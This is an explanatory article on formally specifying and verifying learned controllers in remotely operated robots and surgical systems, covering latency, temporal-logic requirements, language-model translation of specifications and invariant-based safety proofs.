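# Formal Verification and Certification of AI Controllers in Remotely Operated Robots

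## Remote robot control, and where learned components enter it

Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a person, called the operator, at a distance through a communication link. Surgeons use it to operate on patients in other cities, and emergency services and industrial firms use it for disaster response, inspection and work in hazardous places. Teleoperation is decades old. In 1997 engineers presented a car that an operator drove remotely with a joystick, using a camera and ultrasound sensors to monitor the road, and in 2001 surgeons operated across the Atlantic.

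For most of that time, programmers wrote the robot's control software by hand and the operator supplied the judgement. Many newer systems also contain learned components, which are parts of the control software whose behaviour comes from training on data. These translate the operator's gestures, correct commands, recognise objects and sometimes run the robot alone for a while. They make robots more capable but harder to predict. Two established practices, formal verification and certification, are relevant to this problem, but both were developed for machines whose workings an engineer could read. Formal verification shows, by proof or exhaustive computation, that a model of a system meets its specification (a precise statement of required or forbidden behaviour) in every case covered. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements.

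### The loop and its latency

A teleoperated robot works in a loop. Sensors on the robot measure its state, and a link carries the measurements to the operator's station, where a screen or force-feedback handle presents them. The operator responds with a hand movement, which the station turns into a command and sends back over the link. The robot executes the command, which changes the state that the sensors measure next. In the randomised trial *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, published in the BMJ in January 2026, the loop ran from a surgeon's console through a network to robotic arms beside the patient.

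Latency is the time between the sensors measuring a state and a command based on that state taking effect. Every stage of the loop adds to it, including the operator's response. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) models a system with a learned agent at the robot's end and separates three delays: in the operator's signal to the agent, in the sensor feedback from the robot, and in the agent's action to the robot. All three delays vary over time, a variation called jitter.

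Published latency figures are hard to compare because some are one-way and others round-trip, and network measurements exclude the time a person needs to respond. Reported delays are shorter in telesurgery than in road vehicles. MedicalBrief gives the BMJ trial's mean round trip as 20.1 to 47.5 ms over distances of 1,000 to 2,800 km, and *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, a series of five operations, reports a mean of 12 ms over a wired network. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way latency between its robotaxis and remote staff at about 150 ms for centres in the United States and 250 ms for those abroad. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 inquiry into seven American firms by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, May Mobility reported a one-way latency of 100 to 140 ms, with a worst case of 500 ms. Motional's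 data take 300 ms from vehicle to operator and 80 ms back, a total of 380 ms before adding the operator's reaction time.

Average latency can also hide an upward trend. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network*, Kokkinis, Hernandez Herranz and Zhang (2026) loaded a real 5G cell with competing traffic while an operator steered a spaceship through a virtual game. The median round-trip time was 113.2 ms, and latency grew by an average of 5.5 ms per second of the task. Giving the control traffic priority reduced the median to 15.7 ms. A safety argument that assumes a fixed latency therefore needs an upper bound on it, not a mean.

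### Direct, shared and supervisory control

Under direct control, the robot executes what the operator commands. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, a review by Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), found that surgical robots still work mainly this way, and the BMJ trial is a current example. Tesla told the senator's office that its remote staff can also take direct control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

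Under shared control, the operator and the software both shape the command. *Stiffness Copilot* (2026) defines shared control for teleoperation as real-time blending of human commands with an assistive policy. In the vehicle systems reviewed in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), the software instead passes the operator's steering through if it judges the manoeuvre safe and overrides it if a collision is near. These systems all use model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the next few moments of motion against a written model of the vehicle. Shared control therefore doesn't require a learned controller, but it does require working perception, which is now usually learned.

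Under supervisory control, the operator sets goals, chooses among plans or answers questions, while software on the robot runs the fast part of the control loop. Majstorović and colleagues call the nearest equivalent remote assistance. An operator might click waypoints on a camera image, or draw a polygon around a harmless object that a self-driving car has mistaken for an obstacle. Waymo's remote staff work this way, responding to requests from the cars, with about 70 staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. According to Waymo, the driving software can reject their advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey doubts how much protection this provides, because federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

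The control arrangement determines what a safety case has to cover. Under direct control, a late command is itself a hazard, so the analysis should include the communication link. Short delays matter less under supervisory control, but the safety case then has to show that the onboard software behaves safely.

### Where the learned components sit

A learned component can enter as early as the translation of the operator's hand movements into robot hand movements, which is needed because the two hands differ in shape and joints. The traditional method solves an optimisation problem at each step, with constraints that keep the result within what the robot can execute. *HumDex* (2026), a teleoperation system for humanoid robots, instead uses a small neural network, trained on paired examples, to convert the three-dimensional positions of five fingertips into joint angles for the robot hand.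 The network is fast, but a plain regression of this kind has no explicit constraints. A proof also needs a specification, and there is no agreed one for whether the robot hand does what the operator meant. According to *Geometric Retargeting* (2025), which trains a similar mapping, it remains unclear which simple criteria best define a good translation from human to robot hand.

Further along, a learned component can add assistance to the command. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, built a "residual copilot" for a robot arm that threads nuts, meshes gears and inserts pegs with clearances under 1 mm. At each step the arm executes

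$$a_t = a_t^h \oplus \alpha\, a_t^{\text{res}},$$

where $a_t^h$ is the operator's command, $a_t^{\text{res}}$ is a correction from a neural network, $\alpha$ sets the correction's physical scale, and $\oplus$ combines the two (by addition for position, by composition for rotation). The network learned in simulation, by trial and error, against a stand-in for the operator that replays the closest matches from less than five minutes of recorded teleoperation. In trials with 16 people it raised success among novices and speed among experienced operators. The method rests on an assumption that matters for safety: that people command the arm in much the same way with assistance as without it. If they come to lean on the copilot, it will meet commands unlike those it trained on.

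Where the assistance runs also makes a difference. Kokkinis and colleagues placed theirs at the remote end, with the rule

$$a_t = (1-\beta)\, a^{\text{op}}_{t-\tau_t} + \beta\, a^{\text{agent}}_t.$$

The formula combines the operator's command, which is $\tau_t$ old when it arrives, with the agent's current command, and $\beta$ sets the agent's share. In a test with one operator playing a game, with no physical robot, the assistance cut mean completion time by 20.6% under congestion. However, if the operator commands a stop, the agent's share of the motion continues unless the agent also stops.

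Perception is the third place where learned components enter, and the others often depend on it. The copilot of Sha and colleagues gets the positions of nuts and pegs from FoundationPose, a learned model that estimates an object's position and orientation from camera images. The team added artificial errors to these positions during training so that the copilot would tolerate wrong estimates. A surgical robot computes its instruments' positions from its joints, and the results can be wrong because the cables stretch and the instruments bend. *Endoscopic Depth Estimation Based on Deep Learning* (2025) describes how learned depth estimates from the endoscope can correct these positions and help construct virtual fixtures, which are software boundaries that resist or guide the instrument. The accuracy of these boundaries then depends on the accuracy of the depth estimates.

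Finally, a learned component can act alone, either because the link has failed or because the operator has delegated a subtask. *Prompt2Auto* (2025) describes a robot arm whose software detects that the operator has dropped out and completes the skill in progress. *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) uses a learned router to pass control back and forth between the operator and an on-board model. In its tests, an arm placed toy ducks on a plate while software imposed delays and packet loss on the operator's commands. Nine of ten trials succeeded with the router, compared with five of ten for the on-board model alone and ten of ten for continuous teleoperation. With so few trials, the 95% interval for the router's success rate runs from about 60% to 98%. Supervisors also switched control manually four times across two of the trials.

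Two details of TEAR matter more for safety than the success rates do. First, the router is a learned component, a small network that takes as input the state of the link, the joint positions and cues from an image model that scores how the task is going. On recorded simulation episodes containing seven handovers by an expert, it detected two. Second, when the operator's latest command was more than 500 ms old, the arm held its last position. Holding still only delays the task when the load is a duck on a table, which may be why continuous teleoperation did so well, but it might not be safe for a car in traffic or an instrument in moving tissue.

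Surgery offers the clearest cases of delegated subtasks. In the 32 studies that Colan and colleagues reviewed, robots steer the endoscope, hold tissue under tension or suck away blood while the surgeon operates. One system uses a neural network to find the blood. The studies used physical models of anatomy, simulations or tissue outside the body, so none of this evidence comes from patients.

### Vision-language-action models

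The on-board controller in TEAR is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which blends such a model with an operator's commands, gives a typical interface. The model receives frames from two cameras, the current state of the arm and a sentence naming the task. It returns batches of actions, each made up of seven numbers, six for the gripper's motion through space and one for opening or closing it. A controller can be slow even if it runs on the robot. On the physical arm, the model planned about twice a second, eight steps at a time, so the arm moved for roughly half a second on each set of images.

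A VLA typically has several billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GR00T-N1.7-3B, the model that Zhang and colleagues ran on their physical arm, has 3 billion, as its name indicates. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, has 7 billion.

Nobody can read a VLA's behaviour off its parameters. A hand-written controller may contain a line that stops the arm when the distance falls below 1 mm, and an engineer can find that line and check it. A VLA has no such line because training adjusts all the parameters together until the outputs match the examples. Any cautious behaviour is therefore spread across many parameters and depends on what the cameras see. An engineer can compute the action for any one image, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so there are far too many possible images to check one by one. Programs exist that analyse a network over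 whole ranges of inputs, but they work on much smaller networks.

In practice, people learn how a VLA behaves by running it. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues moved a target object step by step away from its position in the training data, and the model's success rate fell steeply. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that learned robot policies in general are prone to such failures when conditions differ from their training data, and also to adversarial inputs, which are small, deliberate changes to an image that alter the robot's action.

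### Testing, verification, validation and certification

Testing means running the system, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases. It provides evidence about those cases and, if they are chosen carefully, about similar ones. Falsification is a more aggressive form of testing that searches for an input that makes the system violate its specification. Finding such an input is conclusive evidence of a violation, but one may still exist if the search finds nothing.

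Formal verification aims to cover every case. In model checking, one of its main techniques, a program explores all possible executions of a discrete model of the system and either confirms that they meet the specification or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates it. The result applies only to the model, so if the model assumes a latency of at most 200 ms and the link sometimes takes 500 ms, the robot may still hit something even though the proof is correct.

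Validation checks whether the specification and the model were right in the first place. A proof that an instrument never crosses a line is of little use if the line is in the wrong place. Usage of the term varies, and Manganaris and colleagues count falsification among validation methods. Certification draws on all of these kinds of evidence, but people make the decision about a product and its use, and a proof does not oblige them to certify it.

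A verification method is sound if, given its assumptions, it never classifies an unsafe case as safe. A sound method may still reject a robot that would have stopped in time. Engineers accept such false alarms in exchange for the guarantee, until the method rejects everything.

### An instrument approaching a boundary

Consider a remotely operated instrument moving in a straight line towards a boundary, such as the wall of a blood vessel. Let $d$ be its distance from the boundary.

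- The instrument must stay at least 1 mm away: $d \ge 1$ mm at all times.
- It moves at up to 20 mm/s.
- It can brake at 200 mm/s².
- Latency is 200 ms if the operator's side decides when to brake, and 10 ms if a computer on the robot decides.

Until a new command takes effect, the instrument keeps following the old one, possibly at full speed. The 200 ms is the whole delay from measurement to braking. That is slower than the telesurgery links above and in the range of the vehicle links. It is optimistic if a person, rather than software at the console, has to notice the danger. The 10 ms assumes a short calculation on the robot, far faster than a VLA that plans twice a second. The setup also assumes that the distance is known exactly and that both latencies are constant, which does not hold in any real system. The command to advance may come from the surgeon's hand, from a learned correction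 on top of it, or from a model that has taken over after a dropout. The problem is to find the distance at which braking must begin.

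## Writing safety requirements in temporal logic

The rule that the instrument must stay at least 1 mm from the boundary is nearly a formal specification, because it specifies a quantity, a threshold and a time span. Most safety requirements are vaguer at first. An engineer has to translate them into formulas with only one possible meaning before anyone can prove them or check them automatically. These formulas are usually written in temporal logics, which describe how a system behaves over time.

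### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) for computer programs in 1977. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the gripper is closed". The connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒) join them, and temporal operators extend the result over time:

- $G\,\varphi$, "always φ", means that φ holds now and at every later moment.
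- $F\,\varphi$, "eventually φ", means that φ holds now or at some later moment.
- $\varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2$, "φ₁ until φ₂", means that φ₂ holds now or at some later moment, and φ₁ holds at every moment before that.

Temporal operators can be nested. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. The first requirement contains $G\,F\,O_1$, where $O_1$ means "the robot is in office 1". This formula means that at every moment, the robot must be in office 1 either then or later, so it can never stop visiting for good.

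The definitions of temporal operators can differ from everyday usage. An engineer might write "the arm stays still until the surgeon confirms" as $\textit{still}\;U\;\textit{confirm}$. If the surgeon never confirms, the arm violates this formula even if it never moves, because $U$ requires the confirmation to happen eventually. The intended formula is probably $(\textit{still}\;U\;\textit{confirm}) \lor G\,\textit{still}$.

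LTL also doesn't measure time, so a robot that stops next week satisfies "eventually stop". The tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes a robot that must check the kitchen every hour and the other rooms every other hour. Expressing this requirement calls for a logic with time limits.

### Signal temporal logic and the robustness margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numbers in two places. Its basic statements, called predicates, compare a measured signal with a threshold, and its temporal operators carry a time interval, counted from the moment at which the formula applies. With the distance $d$ in millimetres and the length of the operation, $T$, in seconds, the requirement on the instrument becomes

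$$G_{[0,T]}\,(d \ge 1).$$

STL also provides a robustness margin, which measures by how much a recorded behaviour satisfies or violates the formula. The margin is positive for satisfaction and negative for violation.

| Formula | Robustness margin |
|---|---|
| $d \ge c$ | $d - c$ |
| $\varphi_1 \land \varphi_2$ | the smaller of the two margins |
| $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the smallest margin of φ in the interval |
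| $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the largest margin of φ in the interval |

Suppose the robot measures distances of 6, 4, 2.5 and 1.5 mm. The margins of $d \ge 1$ are 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 mm, and "always" takes the smallest, so the margin of the whole requirement is 0.5 mm. A further reading of 0.8 mm would lower it to −0.2 mm. For "eventually $d \ge 1$" the margin would be 5 mm, the largest of the four, because the condition has to hold at only one moment.

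The margin describes a recording and doesn't predict what comes next. An instrument 1.5 mm from the wall has a margin of 0.5 mm whether it is stationary or advancing at full speed. Margins for different requirements may also have different units. If one is 0.5 mm and another is 0.2 newtons, "and" returns the smaller number, 0.2, which is neither a distance nor a force. Engineers therefore need to scale the signals before combining them.

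### Three requirements for remote operation

A distance rule alone doesn't cover contact, a failing link or a disagreement between operator and software. A force cap is the simplest addition:

$$G_{[0,T]}\,(f \le 2).$$

Here $f$ is the contact force at the instrument's tip in newtons, and 2 is an illustrative limit. At 1.8 newtons, the margin is 0.2 newtons.

The next requirement is that the robot must stop within 0.3 s once commands have been missing for 0.1 s:

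$$G_{[0,T]}\big(\,(g \ge 0.1) \Rightarrow F_{[0,0.3]}\,G_{[0,1]}\,(|v| \le 0.1)\,\big).$$

The signal $g$ is the time in seconds since the robot last received a command, and $v$ is its velocity in mm/s. A speed of up to 0.1 mm/s counts as standing still because a noisy sensor rarely reads exactly zero. Whenever $g$ reaches 0.1 s, the robot must stop within the next 0.3 s and stay still for 1 s. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) gives a formula with the same structure for an oven, which must cool below a temperature limit within 1 s of exceeding it and stay below it for 10 s.

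The inner "always" requires the robot to stand still for a full second, even if commands return sooner. It is easy to forget, and without it a robot could keep moving through a link failure as long as it paused for an instant every 0.3 s. The example instrument can meet the deadline because it brakes from full speed in 0.1 s.

However, the formula covers missing commands but not old ones. If a command arrives every 20 ms but each is 600 ms old, $g$ stays small and the rule never applies. TEAR's limit on the age of the latest command covers this case, so a complete specification needs both the formula and the age limit.

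Finally, the software must not move the robot while the operator is holding a stop:

$$G_{[0,T]}\big(\,(h \ge 1) \Rightarrow (|u| \le 0.1)\,\big).$$

The signal $h$ is 1 while the operator holds the stop and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the software's contribution to the commanded velocity, in mm/s. The blending rule that Kokkinis and colleagues used can violate this formula. Whether any robot can comply depends on where the engineer measures $h$. If $h$ is the state of the button on the console, no robot can, because the signal takes time to cross the link. Compliance is possible if $h$ is the signal that the robot has received, but then the formula doesn't cover the time in transit.

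Some tools accept only part of STL. *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Fawn and Scheutz, 2025) presents a method that turns STL formulas into a constraint that corrects the commands of a learned policy for a simulated arm. The method doesn't allow implication or nested temporal operators. It could handle the distance rule for a flat boundary, but not the rules for lost commands or a held stop.

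### Translating plain language

Several groups use language models to write the formulas. In *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model turns an instruction and a camera image into one STL formula, using predicates from a fixed library. Software splits the formula into subtasks and attaches every "always" requirement to each one. A model predictive controller then moves the arm while a monitor computes the robustness margin. If a safety margin falls too low or a deadline passes, the language model receives the record and plans again. The robots worked without an operator or communication link.

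The main test used 49 simulated tasks with added constraints, such as keep-out regions, orderings and deadlines. STeP completed 80% of them without a violation, while SmolVLA, a VLA that acts directly on the instruction, completed 14%. That comparison favours STeP, which read the objects' positions from the simulator. A fairer comparison is with a version of STeP in which the language model wrote a cost function instead of an STL formula. That version completed 20%, so the explicit formula seems to have helped a great deal. On a physical arm, STeP did better than the cost-function version in all four task categories, by up to 45 percentage points.

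STeP still violated a constraint in 20% of the simulated tasks. Torshizi and colleagues don't score translation separately, so it's unclear how often the formula was wrong and how often the controller failed to satisfy a correct one. The controller can violate a correct formula because it combines the robustness margin with path-tracking error and effort in a weighted sum, so it may give up some margin to reduce error or effort.

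It also optimises a smoothed version of the margin, because the exact minimum is awkward for an optimiser. For margins $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the smoothed minimum is

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{-\beta x_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\beta x_i}}, \qquad \beta = 30.$$

This weighted average is never below the true minimum, but how far above it is depends on the units. For the instrument's margins of 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 mm, it gives 0.5 mm if the distances are expressed in millimetres, but 2.4 mm, almost five times the true margin, if they are expressed in metres. A controller that uses such an approximation therefore also needs an exact check.

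Wording also caused some failures. In a separate benchmark that moved objects or changed the task, STeP succeeded in 54% to 89% of trials in five of six settings. It succeeded in 16% of trials in the sixth, where the instructions varied the goal (for example, "open" versus "turn on").

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested how well language models translate requirements into LTL, using 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The models missed timing that the text only implied, and they read "unless" as a plain "not". In one case, GPT-4o dropped an implication and joined the conditions with "and". The same mistake in the lost-command rule would require commands to be missing at all times.

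*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that newer models handled many requirements well but often wrote one if-then rule backwards. A backwards lost-command rule would let the robot keep moving after a link failure and forbid it from stopping while the link was working. The models also had trouble with requirements about permission, exclusion and who plays which role, and the held-stop rule involves all three.

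A human reviewer may not catch such errors. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people STL specifications for a game of capture the flag. The participants had to judge whether every plan that satisfied a specification would win the game and avoid the opponents. On average, they chose the correct answer out of three 45% of the time. When a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were just as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference.

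Participants in Siu and colleagues' game were worst at spotting specifications that permit a bad outcome, which is the main thing a safety reviewer has to look for. However, a game differs from a safety review, and Siu and colleagues don't claim that their figures carry over to real robots. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found common misunderstandings of "eventually" and "until" even among students and researchers who knew LTL. Their participants were better at translating formulas into English than English into formulas.

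### Giving the formula to the robot's model

Another option is to train a VLA to take the formula as an input alongside the instruction. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated drone flying through warehouses. The formulas were generated from templates, so the experiment tests whether the VLA obeys a formula, not whether requirements are translated into formulas correctly. A network first encodes the formula's structure. The VLA then trains on flights that satisfy the formula, and afterwards on matched pairs of flights, one satisfying the formula and one violating it, to learn to prefer the one that satisfies it.

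| Formulas in the test | Satisfied by the original model | Satisfied by Logic-VLA | Worst margin with Logic-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 41.3% | 82.0% | −1.62 |
| Known structure, new numbers | 50.0% | 74.8% | −3.79 |
| New structure | 56.8% | 82.0% | −2.46 |

Compliance with the formula improved greatly, including for formulas the model had not seen, and the drone's success at its ordinary task fell by at most 1.8 percentage points. But between 18% and 25% of flights still violated the formula, so the formula here influences the model's behaviour but does not guarantee compliance.

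Wang and colleagues also tried training the model to maximise the margin directly. On the formulas used in training, the stronger version of this method reached a mean margin of 2.33, compared with 0.81 for Logic-VLA. But it satisfied fewer formulas (78.8%), its worst margin was −5.79, and task success fell to 45.0%. Because a controller can have a high mean margin and still commit serious violations, a safety argument should report the worst case and the violation rate.

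All the predicates in this experiment compare the drone's $x$, $y$ or $z$ position with a constant. A remotely operated robot would also need signals for contact force, the state of the link and the operator's stop command, and the model would have to learn how to respond to them. Wang and colleagues also assume that the instruction never conflicts with the formula, which is harder to justify when an operator constantly issues new commands.

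### What a correct formula leaves out

Even a perfect translation into temporal logic may not capture what people mean by safe. A surgeon understands "do not damage tissue", but a robot has no signal that measures damage, so the requirement caps force instead. Whether 2 newtons does harm depends on the tissue, the shape of the tip and how long the pressure lasts, and a sharp edge may cut at forces well below the cap.

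"Do not put the glass near the edge" is difficult for a different reason: somebody has to choose a distance for "near", and the robot has to find the glass and the edge in a camera image. According to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), such predicates need an extra classifier or a hand-built detector, which introduces its own errors and may need changing whenever the specification uses a new concept.

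A proof covers only the requirements in its specification. Proving that the instrument satisfies all four formulas above does not rule out harm from old commands, or from the instrument's shaft pressing on something behind the tip. It also does not cover errors in $d$, the robot's estimate of the distance. If the estimate is 0.7 mm too high, an instrument with an estimated margin of 0.5 mm is already over the limit. An instrument that never moves satisfies all four formulas beside a stationary wall, so the specification also needs a requirement to finish the task.

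Requirements can also contradict each other. If a patient's breathing moves the vessel wall towards an instrument that has stopped after a link failure, the robot can't both stand still and keep its distance. An engineer has to decide which requirement takes priority, because the temporal logic doesn't determine it.

### Other sources of requirements

One response is to learn specifications from examples, which is called specification mining. *Specification mining and automated task planning for autonomous robots* (2020) learned temporal-logic formulas from six videos of a person setting a table. For the first video, the algorithm found statements that held over fixed ranges of frames, such as 1 to 117. It then compared the videos and replaced the fixed times with variables. Teleoperation suits this approach because the robot can log every command and measurement.

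Recordings of good work seldom show what operators must never do. If surgeons never came closer than 3 mm to a vessel, we can't tell from the data whether that distance is a safety limit or a habit. Learned numbers can also be hard to interpret. For example, Siu and colleagues quote a published formula that requires a velocity of at least 3.31 between times 473 and 490. Manganaris and colleagues found that most robot-learning methods that use mined specifications had been tested only in very simple environments, though a few recent ones had been tested on two-dimensional navigation, simulated locomotion and driving.

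In hazard analysis, engineers list the ways the system could hurt someone, trace the causes and write a requirement against each. In one established method, system-theoretic process analysis, they consider what happens if each command in the control loop is missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. For the operator's commands, this leads to the lost-command rule and to a limit on the age of commands, which the formula above lacked. The requirements still depend on what the analysts think of, and no calculation shows that the list is complete. They are also written in ordinary sentences, so the translation errors can return, and someone still has to justify each threshold.

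Kapoor and colleagues define the missing predicates on images. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tends to give similar scenes embeddings that are close together. The engineer supplies reference images of a concept, such as a glass at the edge of a table. The predicate is true when the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding is at most a threshold ε. "Always" and "eventually" then work as before. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (2025) uses nested "eventually" operators to require that a robot reach two places in order, each defined by a reference embedding.

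In one worked example, the requirement is that the gripper never grasps an object, and ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distances to images of an ungrasped object are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin, ε minus the distance, is positive in the first three frames and about −0.02 in the last, when the gripper closes on the object. Unlike the instrument's 0.5 mm, this margin has no physical unit, so nobody can say whether 0.02 is a near miss.

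Choosing ε requires recordings in which someone has labelled when the concept is present. It also involves a trade-off between missed events and false detections. In a simulated navigation task, a threshold chosen by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to limit the rate of missed events, raised the share of true events detected from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%.

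On recordings of real robot arms, the predicates achieved a mean F1 score of 0.81, a measure that combines those two shares and equals 1 for perfect detection. The method got the order of events right in four of five recordings and failed on the one in which the network gave different phases of the task similar embeddings. Glasses 2 cm and 10 cm from the edge could be just as hard to tell apart.

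## Mathematical proofs about the control design

After writing the formula $G_{[0,T]}(d \ge 1)$, an engineer still has to show that the robot satisfies it. A proof can show this for every speed and starting distance, but it requires a mathematical model of the robot.

### Motion and decisions in one model

A robot moves continuously, and differential equations describe that motion, but its software makes decisions at separate moments. A hybrid system is a model that includes both the motion and the decisions.

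Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013), in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, explain a language for such models called differential dynamic logic. Engineers write the model as a short "hybrid program", which they reason about but never run. It has these building blocks:

- $x := \theta$ gives $x$ the value θ, and $x := *$ gives it any value at all.
- $?Q$ discards every run in which $Q$ is false at that point.
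- $\alpha;\beta$ performs α and then β, while $\alpha \cup \beta$ performs either one.
- $\alpha^*$ repeats α any number of times.
- $\{x' = f(x)\ \&\ Q\}$ lets time pass while $x$ follows the differential equation, for any duration as long as $Q$ stays true.

The formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that φ holds after every run of α. Because a run can end at any point of a movement, φ must hold along the whole path, not just at its end.

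The model's nondeterministic choices have no probabilities attached, so a proof has to hold for every possible outcome. The operator's command can be modeled as one of these choices, written $u := *$, which lets $u$ take any value. The theorem then covers commands from a careful surgeon or a careless one, as well as corrupted messages.

### When the instrument must brake

Suppose the example instrument approaches the wall at speed $v$. For the latency τ it continues at that speed and covers $v\tau$. It then brakes with deceleration $a$ and covers another $v^2/(2a)$ before it stops. To stop at least 1 mm from the wall, it has to start with

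$$d \ge 1 + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 mm/s, with braking at 200 mm/s², the last term is 1 mm. If the command to brake comes from the operator's side, the 200 ms latency adds 4 mm and braking must begin at 6 mm. If it comes from a computer on the robot, the 10 ms adds 0.2 mm and braking can wait until 2.2 mm.

These distances depend on several assumptions:

- The robot knows $d$ exactly, the wall stands still, and only the tip can touch it.
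- The speed never exceeds 20 mm/s, even during the latency.
- The brake reaches full strength at once and keeps it until the instrument stops.
- The latency never exceeds τ, and the command to brake always arrives.
- Software checks the distance continuously. A check every 20 ms would add up to 0.4 mm.
- Nobody needs time to react. A surgeon who took 250 ms to notice the danger would need 11 mm instead of 6 mm.

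### Proof by invariant

The control loop may repeat any number of times, so nobody can check it one cycle at a time. The standard solution is a loop invariant, a statement that remains true however often the loop runs. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) explains, using the example of a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track, that the invariant must be true at the start, imply safety, and remain true after each pass.

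In each cycle, the instrument's controller either continues at the current speed or brakes:

$$\big((?\,d \ge 1 + v\tau + \tfrac{v^2}{2a};\; w := 0)\,\cup\, w := a\big);\; t := 0;\; \{d' = -v,\ v' = -w,\ t' = 1\ \&\ v \ge 0 \land t \le \tau\}$$

Here $w$ is the deceleration and $t$ is a clock that limits each cycle to τ. A suitable invariant is $d \ge 1 + v^2/(2a)$, which means that the instrument could still stop in time if it braked now. The proof assumes that this holds at the start. It implies $d \ge 1$, because $v^2/(2a)$ is never negative. That leaves the two choices in the loop:

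- If the instrument brakes, $d$ falls at the rate $v$. The braking distance $v^2/(2a)$ also falls at the rate $v$, so the difference between them stays the same and the invariant survives.
- If it continues, the test guarantees $d \ge 1 + v\tau + v^2/(2a)$ at the start of the cycle. The instrument covers at most $v\tau$, which leaves at least $1 + v^2/(2a)$.

This establishes safety for every starting distance that satisfies the invariant and for any number of cycles. If the operator can also speed up, the test has to use the maximum speed or include a term for acceleration.

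A theorem prover such as KeYmaera X checks each step of such an argument, but people often have to find the invariant themselves. This may be one reason such proofs are uncommon. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) found theorem proving in 18 of 181 papers, compared with 130 for model checking.

### Virtual walls for a surgical robot

*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) applied this kind of proof to an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The eye sockets, ear canals and major arteries lie close together there (Carnegie Mellon, 2013). The surgeon and the robot held the same tool, so there was no communication link, and the robot's control algorithm had no learned component.

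Before the operation, the surgeon encloses the safe region with flat virtual walls. During it, the robot senses the force on the tool and converts it into a velocity. The tool moves freely until it is within a distance $D$ of a wall, then meets growing resistance, and should stop at the wall. In an early version, this resistance slowed all motion near a wall, including motion away from it. The developers therefore switched to a formula that reduces only the part of the velocity perpendicular to the wall:

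$$p'_{\text{new}} = p' - \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)(p' \cdot n)\,n,$$

where $p'$ is the velocity, $d$ the distance to the wall and $n$ a vector of length 1 pointing from the wall into the safe region. At $d = D$ the formula subtracts nothing, and at $d = 0$ it removes the perpendicular part entirely. With several walls, the software applies the correction for each one in turn. The designers knew that the calculation was irregular where walls met at acute angles, but they didn't know whether this mattered in practice.

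Kouskoulas and colleagues first modelled software that reacts instantly, and proved it safe for a single wall. The real software could take up to 18.2 ms to respond, which might be long enough for a fast tool to cross the whole slow zone. They therefore changed the algorithm to predict the tool's path over the next 18.2 ms and slow the tool in advance, and proved this version safe for one wall too.

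With several walls, the proof attempt failed and led to a counterexample showing that the correction for one wall can push the tool through another. Suppose two walls meet at 60° and the tool is touching the first. The surgeon pushes into that wall at 10 mm/s while moving along it towards the corner at 5 mm/s. The first correction removes the push and leaves the movement along the wall, which brings the tool towards the second wall at 4.3 mm/s. The second correction cancels this approach by adding 4.3 mm/s directly away from the second wall. Because the angle is acute, half of the added velocity points into the first wall, and the tool passes through it at about 2.2 mm/s.

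The redesigned algorithm multiplies the tool's entire motion by a factor $k$ between 0 and 1. If the tool would move 0.5 mm towards a wall within the response time and has only 0.2 mm left, $k$ is 0.4. Each further wall can lower $k$ but never raise it. This solves the problem because the distance to any wall at time $t$ is $d_0 + k\,\Delta(t)$, where $d_0$ is the distance at the start of the step and $\Delta(t)$ is the change without slowing. If $d_0$ and $d_0 + k\,\Delta(t)$ are both safe, the distance is also safe for any smaller $k$. The disadvantage is that a tool pressed into a wall stops altogether instead of sliding along it.

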